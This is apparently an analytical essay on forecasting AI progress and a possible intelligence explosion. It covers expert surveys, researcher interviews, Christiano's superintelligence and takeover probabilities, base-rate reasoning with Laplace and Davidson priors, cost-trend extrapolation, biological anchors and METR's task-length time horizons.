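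Asking what a panel will agree on makes a vague event easier to score, but the answers are easy to misreport. In another question, experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched events. The average was 23%, and the institute at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. It later restored the original wording. The expected share and the probability can differ when the outcome is ambiguous. For example, if a quarter of the panel would see rapid progress whatever happened and the rest never would, the correct answer is about 25% even when everyone knows exactly what will happen.

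The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to expect its panel's dates to move closer, but it is unclear by how much, because AGI on this definition requires much more than a high score on any existing benchmark.

### What researchers say about automated AI research

The surveys reduce each opinion to a number. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) examines the reasons behind such opinions, using interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

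Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But in 16 interviews, participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned the supply of computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Many participants were therefore worried about an event they were not sure could happen.

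Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from deciding what to research, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that many research ideas are mediocre and only a few are excellent, and that models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise an excellent idea in advance. Two participants thought that AI would have no trouble producing ideas, and that the bottleneck would be telling the good ones from the bad. This is a more specific form of Dreyfus's objection, and researchers could test it by comparing how well AI systems and people pick the experiments that succeed.

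Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said that they had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments turn out to be false, which is relevant evidence that outsiders mostly lack. But participants also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for these companies, and that companies dependent on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics have incentives too, and one said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks looking like a crackpot. A researcher's workplace therefore doesn't indicate whether their view is right.

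The study is better evidence of which arguments researchers use than of how many accept them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They make no claim about the views of the field as a whole.

### The September 2026 warning

A year after those interviews, 22 researchers put their names to a much more public statement, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern machine learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

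Their confidence varies from claim to claim. They say that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". They base their mid-2028 date for automating months-long research projects on "tentative extrapolations". A footnote shows that this date depends on one measure, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, continuing to double about every three months. They say only that preliminary evidence suggests automation could set off an intelligence explosion.

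They don't give a probability for an explosion, and the evidence they cite would make a precise one hard to defend. Whether progress speeds up or fades after full automation depends on how much each increase in research effort achieves. They use estimates of this for three areas of AI research. The central estimates are all high enough for progress to accelerate, but in two areas the plausible range includes values that are too low. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed, and have no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as long training runs would hold progress back. They say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an explosion requires, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

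The paper is mostly a conditional forecast without a number, by the definitions used here. Its claim that the automation of AI research is "on track" will have been wrong if people still do most of that research in 2031. No outcome could disprove the claim that an intelligence explosion "could" follow, and the paper concedes in a note that it is hard to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to recognise one. This vagueness does little harm to the paper's purpose, because its main recommendation, that governments collect better data and prepare, would be sensible even at a modest probability.

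Newspapers led with the co-authors' names, and Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. The 22 co-authors are not a representative sample, since people who disagreed with the paper would not have signed it. Their prominence does show that some insiders take the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Pachocki and Clark can see how their companies' systems perform before the public can, but the paper relies almost entirely on published evidence, which readers can judge for themselves.

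### Paul Christiano's numbers

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He used "superintelligence" to mean AI systems so much better than people at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling them. Christiano helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and he led AI safety work for the American government. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

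He put the risk of AI taking over within the year closer to 10% than 1%, allowing for the possibility that developers will slow down, and significantly higher if they do not. In public lectures that month, he said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover roughly a coin flip. These estimates are for different events under different conditions, and a headline that puts "one in three" next to "takeover" combines two of the estimates.

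In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano says that no quantitative model or reference class can settle the probability of a takeover, so any figure is somebody's subjective opinion. One reason he gave for his own estimate was a surge of mathematical results produced with AI in October. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he believes these results surpassed those of the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. He acknowledged that it is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but he expects companies to put far more effort into automating it.

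Another reason was new reporting that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to thezvi, a widely read AI blog, the same reports led the AI Futures Project to move its forecasts to earlier dates. The blog's author agreed with the direction of these changes but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also complained that most of the evidence had been available for months. If so, part of the sudden shift came from forecasters updating later than they should have.

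Christiano's forecast has a deadline, which makes it far easier to score than most. If development does not slow down, we can compare his one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 with the 1% of a hypothetical sceptic. If superintelligence arrives by then, the outcome will favour Christiano by 33 to one. If it does not, the outcome will favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to one, because Christiano also thought that result more likely, so it would not refute him. Someone who renewed the same forecast every year would become hard to defend after five or six failures, since even a correct forecaster would see six in a row only about 9% of the time.

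However, the condition may make the forecast impossible to score. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, and nobody has said how long or how widespread a pause must be to count as slowing down. If superintelligence has not arrived by the deadline, people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was not met.

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil doesn't expect the full automation of work until around 2040. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that either would justify a serious plan. In deciding whether governments should prepare, that difference matters less than the gap between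 either estimate and one of 0.1%.

### Too early, then too late

Sceptics often cite Simon's 1965 forecast, and believers often cite the Olympiad result. Both examples can be typical, because forecasters were mostly asked about different things. The forecasts that set dates too early were about general human-level ability, years or decades ahead, while those that set dates too late were mostly about a named test a few years away.

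Forecasters made both mistakes about chess. Simon and Newell expected a computer champion by 1967, and in 1989 most of Levy's respondents expected one after 1997. The machine that won in 1997 could only play chess. Researchers had once thought that beating the world champion would require something like general intelligence, so they were wrong about what the achievement would mean as well as when it would happen. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on every benchmark and still overestimate how close that progress brings us to a machine that can do a scientist's job.

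Neither the early nor the recent record of AI forecasts contains as many independent mistakes as it seems to. Both are therefore weaker grounds than they appear for correcting new forecasts, whether by adding decades, as the early record suggests, or by subtracting years, as the recent one does. Simon, Minsky and their colleagues shared the belief that programs for reasoning with symbols would soon scale up to real problems. Recent forecasters mostly shared a failure to foresee what much larger models and budgets would achieve. Christiano has made the recent mistake too. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that his most obvious error was that things "moved way faster than I anticipated". He is right to learn from this, but a forecaster who always corrects for the latest error will overshoot when the pace changes.

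The recent errors are some evidence that machines able to do AI research will arrive within years, and they count against confident claims that this will take a century. The older errors are a reason to be wary of any forecast that names a specific year.

Neither kind of error involves the step that would make the event an explosion. From 1955 until very recently, people did nearly all the research that produced AI progress, so all of these forecasts were about what human researchers would achieve. Someone who had predicted the Olympiad gold medal to the month would have shown that they understood well how fast people were improving AI, but they would have had no data on whether an automated laboratory's second improvement would come faster than its first.

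## Choosing a base rate for an event that has never happened

An intelligence explosion has never happened, so some forecasters decide what kind of event it would be and count how often such events occur. But it would be several kinds of event at once: a burst of progress in one technology, probably a change in the growth rate of the world economy, and the fulfilment of a prediction that people have made since the 1960s. Each description gives a different reference class, and so a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Weather forecasters can test several classes against a few hundred days of outcomes and keep the one that predicts best, but nobody can do that for an event that happens at most once.

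### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts, the group that surveys AI researchers, has also looked for sudden advances in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures a jump by how many years it was ahead of the previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine raises the record to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

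*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends and finds sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of them, and to at least a century in 15. Some trends were too irregular to show what normal progress would have looked like, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly broke the pattern. Ten events produced clear jumps of more than a century. One was the arrival of nuclear weapons. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power, and in 1945 the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. The other events include the building of an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

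AI Impacts (2019) found at least one large, clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but offers this figure only as a loose upper bound on the base rate for technology in general. The researchers were looking for jumps, and they collected candidates through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for suggestions, and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises. They warned that their sample was "heavily skewed" towards jumps.

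*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a blog post, tried to remove this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 (24%) had shown a big jump. The author then guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8%. This sample is fairer than AI Impacts' sample, though the author judged each technology more quickly. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in only three, whereas the author had rated seven of the eight as plausible big jumps.

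Turning such a share into a yearly rate requires a starting date, and the choice of date strongly affects the result. When the blogger counted from the first mention of each technology, the average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years, a rate of about 0.1% a year. When the blogger left out printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later, the average wait fell to 88 years, a rate of about 1% a year.

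It is also doubtful that an intelligence explosion belongs in this class. If AI progress doubled in speed every six months and researchers measured it every month, each measurement would lie only slightly above the latest trend, and no jump would appear. A jump can also fail to lead to further progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and remained unsurpassed on many measures for about four decades.

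Lasting changes in the rate of progress are a better match. Grace counted a sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. For example, after the discovery of a new family of superconductors in the 1980s, the annual rise in the record temperature for superconductivity went from 0.41 kelvin to 5.7. But people found these better materials, and the superconductors themselves played no part in the search for the next ones. The blogger acknowledged that the jump rates might apply only while humans do the research, which would no longer be the case in an intelligence explosion.

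### Changes in the growth of the world economy

Robin Hanson used a reference class with far fewer members. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he described how tools help improve other tools, as when better lathes make better drills, which help make better lathes. Sometimes a set of tools enters what he called a storm of mutual improvement. These storms usually end quickly, and he thought "no more than three" in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He compared the arrival of AI with the times when humans displaced chimps, farmers displaced hunters and industry displaced farming.

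Farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. Counting farming and industry as two transformations since then gives a base rate of one in 5,000 per year, or 0.2% per decade. But a year in ancient Egypt brought far less technological progress than a year does now, so it also offered less opportunity for a transformation. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) therefore makes the chance of a transformation in each year proportional to that year's progress. It also assumes two transformative developments in history, and its upper limit is about one in 130 for a modern year, or more than 7% per decade.

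Davidson's way of counting makes more sense for events that result from research. But two events are very few to estimate a rate from. If a historian added electricity to the list, the rate would rise by half.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a different reading of the same history, using estimates of world population since one million BC. He argued that more people produce more inventions, and that inventions let the world support more people. The growth rate should then rise in proportion to the population, as it roughly did in his figures until the twentieth century. With this kind of growth, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If history followed this pattern, acceleration is normal and needs no rare event to start it.

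The early figures are weak evidence for this, however. There are no census records from 10,000 BC, estimates of the world's population in the year 1 differ by about a factor of two, and historians still argue about much later figures. Data this rough can't show whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few steps with steady growth between them, and the two readings imply very different base rates. We would need to ask how often a step occurs if growth came in steps, or why the acceleration stopped if it was continuous.

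The acceleration did stop, at least for population, whose growth rate peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved. People who expect an explosion reply that economic growth stopped producing more inventors because richer people chose to have fewer children, and that AI researchers would restore the link because they can be copied. That may be true, but it is an argument about how AI would work, and Kremer's data can't confirm it.

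Such curves can be misleading. Grace reported that the largest ships of the Royal Navy grew along a similar curve, which headed for infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if we assume steady exponential growth, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we assume the accelerating curve. The accelerating curve therefore makes the ship look almost normal, but it also predicted ships of unlimited size within about a decade.

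### A record made up only of failures

Sceptics often prefer to count failed predictions of transformation. People who scored futurists' predictions reported hit rates from 3% to 94%, so this reference class has no agreed base rate. If we count only predictions that human-level AI would arrive by some date now past, the rate is zero. But the rate for any invention is zero until it arrives, so the same reasoning in 1902 would have given powered flight no chance of arriving in 1903.

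The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get a probability above zero from a record of unbroken failure. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assume at first that every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each failure makes the high values less plausible. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is

1/(n + 2)

It is as if, before the first real trial, we had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure.

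Davidson applied this rule to artificial general intelligence, which he defined as computer programs able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He started the clock in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. By 2026 there had been 70 years without success, so the rule gives 1/72 for the next year. The chance of ten more failures is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81

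or about 88%, which leaves about 12% for success within ten years.

Davidson did not trust this figure. Before any failures, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten. Even the optimists at Dartmouth would have found those odds absurd. The results also depend on the length of a trial. With one-month trials, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99%.

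Davidson's remedy was to choose the first-year chance himself, using what we know about hard research projects. If that chance is 1/N, the chance in the next year after n failures is

1/(N + n/v)

where v, the number of imaginary successes, controls how quickly failure changes our minds. Suppose N is 100. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson found the first change too large and the second too small, and preferred a v between 0.5 and 1.

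If v is 1 and the first-year chance is 1/300, 70 years of failure reduce the next year's chance to 1/370. The chance of ten more years of failure is then 369/379, which leaves about a 2.6% chance of success within ten years. The same 70 failures gave 12% before because the starting assumption was different.

Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-year chance. The table converts his figures into ten-year probabilities from 2026, using the same formula with v = 1.

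| Reference class | First-year chance | Success within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 12% |
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field is trying to build, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 2.6% |
| The same, lower limit | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 5.6% |
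| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class. His data for it come from 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. A reply in *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, an online discussion of his work, acknowledges that the list omits many failed projects, which he tried to allow for in his conservative estimate. The data are best for mathematical conjectures, but he thought that class the least relevant because proving a theorem has little in common with building a general intelligence. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300, and called all the arguments behind it fairly weak.

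He also tried defining trials by research effort and by the computing power used to develop AI, since both were growing quickly. His central estimate for 2021 to 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power. He then combined these methods, allowing some chance that general AI is impossible, and got about 8%, within a range of 1% to 18%.

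A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to Davidson's framework, called the framework useless because nothing in AI research corresponds to a "first trial" with a sensible probability. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but Davidson's numbers don't depend on the idea of a trial. When v is 1, a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to even odds that the work will take less than 300 years, and people can accept or reject that estimate without thinking of each year as a trial.

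The more serious problem is that the classes leave so much room for choice. In 2013, MIRI argued that nobody should be even 70% confident that human-level AI was more than a century away. Davidson's formula, with years as trials, v equal to 1 and a first-year chance of 1/300, would have put the probability at 78% that year, which is above MIRI's limit even though both positions look modest.

Under this framework, a long run of failures greatly lowers the estimated chance of success only if the starting estimate was high. Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's annual estimate from 1/2 to 1/72, but they cut a starting estimate of 1/300 only to 1/370. People sometimes cite the decades of failure as proof that success soon is very unlikely, but anyone who gives general AI less than a 1% chance over the next decade must have some other reason, such as a belief that the problem is extremely hard.

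These figures estimate the chance that general AI arrives. The chance that it arrives within ten years and also leads to an intelligence explosion is lower, but Davidson's reference classes don't show how much lower.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the choice of comparison

In late 2008, Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind. Much of their disagreement was about method. Hanson favoured the outside view, which starts from how similar cases turned out, while Yudkowsky favoured the inside view, which starts from the causes at work in the particular case.

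Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its own tools until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. The team had the right idea years before almost anyone else and used its own tools, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed.

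Hanson concluded that useful tools require a few key insights and thousands of small improvements, and that the improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason to expect a small team of AI minds to be an exception.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had "the wrong list". He thought farming set too low a standard, and that the proper comparisons were the two earlier occasions when something had taken over the world. He did not count farming or industry among them. One of his examples was the human brain. He explained the difference between brains and Engelbart's team partly by what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster, whereas a better AI researcher might produce a much better one. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would gain more from their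 earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose a reference class that suited his conclusion. Hanson counted the developments that changed the world economy but not those that fizzled out, and Yudkowsky counted successful takeovers but not the new forms of life or intelligence that came to nothing. Neither class gives a probability, because we don't know what fraction of cases succeeded. Engelbart's team is a single case, and Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never claimed it might take over the world.

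A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* similarly accused people of picking the time window and the measure to fit a story about the history of technology. The commenter was objecting to attempts to explain away sudden advances, but believers in sudden advances can also pick their evidence, by citing nuclear weapons and leaving out penicillin. AI Impacts expected penicillin to cause a jump in the figures on syphilis, and it did not.

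Engelbart's failure is evidence mainly against the idea that one small team will get far ahead of everyone else. It is much weaker evidence against an explosion across a whole industry, where many companies and their AI systems could supply the thousands of small improvements that Hanson considered necessary. Hanson also noted that farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier transformations because information leaked between competitors. A reader could therefore accept his argument about Engelbart and still expect AI to accelerate AI research.

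### Averaging over classes

One compromise is to average the base rates from several reference classes. MIRI's review cites evidence that the average of a group's forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. The same may hold for base rates from different classes if they err in different directions.

But the result depends on the method of averaging. The two readings of economic history gave roughly 0.2% and 7% per decade. Their ordinary average is 3.6%, which mostly reflects the higher figure, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.2%. A forecaster can also shift the average by adding more classes of the kind they favour. Farming, industry, electricity and computers might look like four independent comparisons even though they all come from one history of economic growth.

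Davidson's version of averaging adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose someone in 1956 gave equal weight to 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 as the chance of general AI in the first year. The 1/10 estimate made success by 2020 very likely, so the lack of success counts heavily against it. By 2020, its weight has dropped from a third to about 7%, and the chance of general AI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. This method reduces the weight of classes that have already predicted badly, but it can't separate two classes that both made success by now unlikely, which are the ones people now disagree about.

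Forecasters can also choose the rule for selecting cases before they see the results, as the blogger did with Wikipedia's list. Davidson suggested a further test, which he had not carried out, in which researchers could collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, apply his method to each, and check whether the probabilities would have been well calibrated. This would show whether the method works for ambitious inventions in general, but not whether AI resembles them.

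### When evidence about the mechanism should take over

Davidson said that his base-rate method is useless for predicting the release of the next iPhone after Apple has announced the date. He also advised against using it when people can measure what fraction of the way to a goal they have come and how fast they are moving, as they could with the number of transistors on a chip.

Intercontinental missiles show that knowing how a technology works can give a better forecast than extrapolating a trend. In 1945 the fastest aircraft crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to get across. Grace pointed out that anyone who watched rockets improve could have predicted that the speed record would jump enormously as soon as a missile had the range. Earlier crossing speeds gave no hint of this jump.

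Arguments from mechanism can also be wrong. Physicists took a successful 1957 theory of superconductivity to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90. The missile calculation relied on well-tested mechanics, while the supposed limit on superconductors extended a theory to materials nobody had yet examined. An account of how AI would improve itself is closer to the superconductor case until it has correctly predicted some measurements.

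Bayes's rule shows how much evidence it takes to overcome a base rate. Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.2% and another at 7%, the two rates from economic history, and both see evidence that is 20 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to about 4% and the second to about 60%, so the choice of reference class still matters a great deal. If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely, they should move to about 67% and 99%. Both now think an explosion is more likely than not, and the choice of reference class matters much less.

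Direct evidence already deserves more weight than Davidson's prior in forecasting when machines will be able to do AI research. He deliberately left out evidence of how close AI systems were to that goal, and in 2021 he warned that this made his near-term figures too high. The same omission could now make them too low, because AI systems write most of the code at some AI companies and a prior based on 70 years of failure doesn't reflect that. The base rates for sudden acceleration deserve more weight than his prior does, because there is far less direct evidence about what happens when AI systems do the research themselves. To change both forecasters' estimates substantially, new evidence would have to show AI-driven gains producing further gains at a rising pace, after accounting for the money, chips and people that companies added in the meantime.

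## Extrapolating trends in computing and AI capability

When people can measure how fast a technology is improving, they can forecast by extending the trend. Researchers have tested this method more thoroughly than any other way of forecasting technology, because they can test it on past data instead of waiting for deadlines to pass. They can take an old price series, forecast the later years using only the earlier ones, and compare the forecast with what happened.

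### Forecasting the past

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for predicting the cost of 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. The data covered 10 to 39 years of production and inflation-adjusted unit cost for each technology. One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936. It holds that cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles.

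Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Information technologies improved rapidly but followed the same kind of curve as the other technologies, and some of the most accurate forecasts were for beer, sodium and cane sugar.

Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to project that electricity from household panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error grew from a factor of two for 2020, giving a range of 3 to 12 cents, to a factor of about five for 2030, giving a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

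Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained this widening with a random walk, using data on 53 technologies. If y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, then

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is that year's random shock. Each year's change starts from wherever the cost is now, so a shock is permanent. Nagy and colleagues had instead fitted a line through the whole series. Solar costs had risen shortly before 2009, so their method predicted a sudden drop back to the line in the first year. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

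A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. The shocks of τ years add up, which contributes τK² to the variance of the error, where K is the typical size of one shock. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past yearly changes, and any mistake in that estimate repeats every year, which contributes τ²K²/m. The typical error is therefore

K√(τ + τ²/m)

With data on five past changes, this comes to about 1.1K after one year, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty. When the forecast covers a longer period than the data, uncertainty about the drift matters more than the shocks.

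Farmer and Lafond also allowed successive shocks to be correlated, and the resulting formula matched the actual forecast errors well, including those where a trend had suddenly changed. Their method gives forecasts with probabilities, such as a roughly 5% chance that solar modules will cost as much in 2030 as they did in 2013. Expert opinion has sometimes done much worse. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

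These tests favour technologies that succeeded, because one that failed in its third year could not supply ten years of data. They also concern unit costs, such as the cost of a tonne of aluminium, which are easier to define than measures of AI capability. Most measures of AI capability are only a few years old, so there is much less historical data for similar tests.

### Ceilings and inputs

Growth that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every year. One has no ceiling, and the other two follow S-curves with different ceilings.

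| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 31,700 | 970 |
| 20 | about 1,050,000 | about 512,000 | 999 |

After five years, the largest gap between the exponential and the S-curve is about 3%, which a small measurement error would hide. If a sceptic fits an S-curve to those five years, the estimated ceiling will mostly reflect noise in the data. Even an experienced forecaster can easily misplace a ceiling, as Modis did when he forecast that internet use would level off at 72%. A believer who fits an exponential assumes that the ceiling is far away. Kurzweil's law rests on the stronger assumption that a new technology will always take over when an old one levels off.

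A trend may also depend on something that can't keep growing. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grew exponentially while costs fell, which makes it hard to tell whether time or production brought costs down. If production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 7% a year, and Moore's law and Wright's law both fit perfectly. If the factories then stop expanding, Moore's law still predicts a 7% fall every year, but Wright's law predicts a slowdown. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws nearly always err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so their past errors rarely help to distinguish them.

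AI developers have increased their spending on chips, data and researchers for as long as people have measured AI progress. If the cost of the largest training run started at $1 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $59 trillion after ten years, or about half of what the world economy now produces in a year. Spending would have to stop tripling long before then, and any progress that depended on that growth would stop too. A chart of capability over time doesn't show how much of the progress depends on growth in spending.

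### Biological anchors

Forecasters cannot date an event from even a reliable trend unless they know what level the trend has to reach. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers would be able to afford transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. She started by assuming that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, an estimated figure. She used this and other comparisons with biology, known as biological anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then projected the price of computing, the efficiency of algorithms and developers' willingness to spend. Her median date was around 2050.

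Nagy, Farmer and Lafond tested trends like the price of computing, but the amount of computation required is not a trend of that kind. Cotra's anchors for it included the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations, and the computation performed by nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹. If the amount that developers can afford doubles every year, it takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold and 56 years to cross the gap between those two anchors. Even someone who knew the computing trend perfectly would therefore be uncertain about the date by half a century. Cotra spread her probability over several anchors, so her median depended heavily on how much weight she gave to each.

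Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay, calling it "the trick that never works". He argued that brains and AI programs use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. How much a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and nobody knew what the relevant algorithms would be. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had compared computers with brains and estimated that human-level machines would arrive by about 2010.

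Karnofsky replied that the anchors could help bound the date even if they couldn't pinpoint it. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks AI needs centuries of further growth in computing, provided that known methods would work with enough computation, but it doesn't justify 2050 as a best guess. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, although the computing trend had stayed much the same, partly because she now thought a less capable system would be enough to transform the world.

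### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability directly. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, and an AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. The AI system attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length here measures difficulty, and an AI system usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person.

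The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The highest value on METR's chart in May 2026 was at least 16 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours. Taking 16 and 4 as exact makes b equal to 1, so the model would have a 94% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 32-hour task.

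The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is too low a success rate for work people need to rely on. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard would delay each milestone without necessarily changing the pace. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% success rate doesn't mean an even chance on every task.

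METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written after she joined METR, explains that measurements had already become noisy because the set contains few very long tasks and METR has more often had to guess how long people would need for them. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, a handful of failures determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings.

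In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

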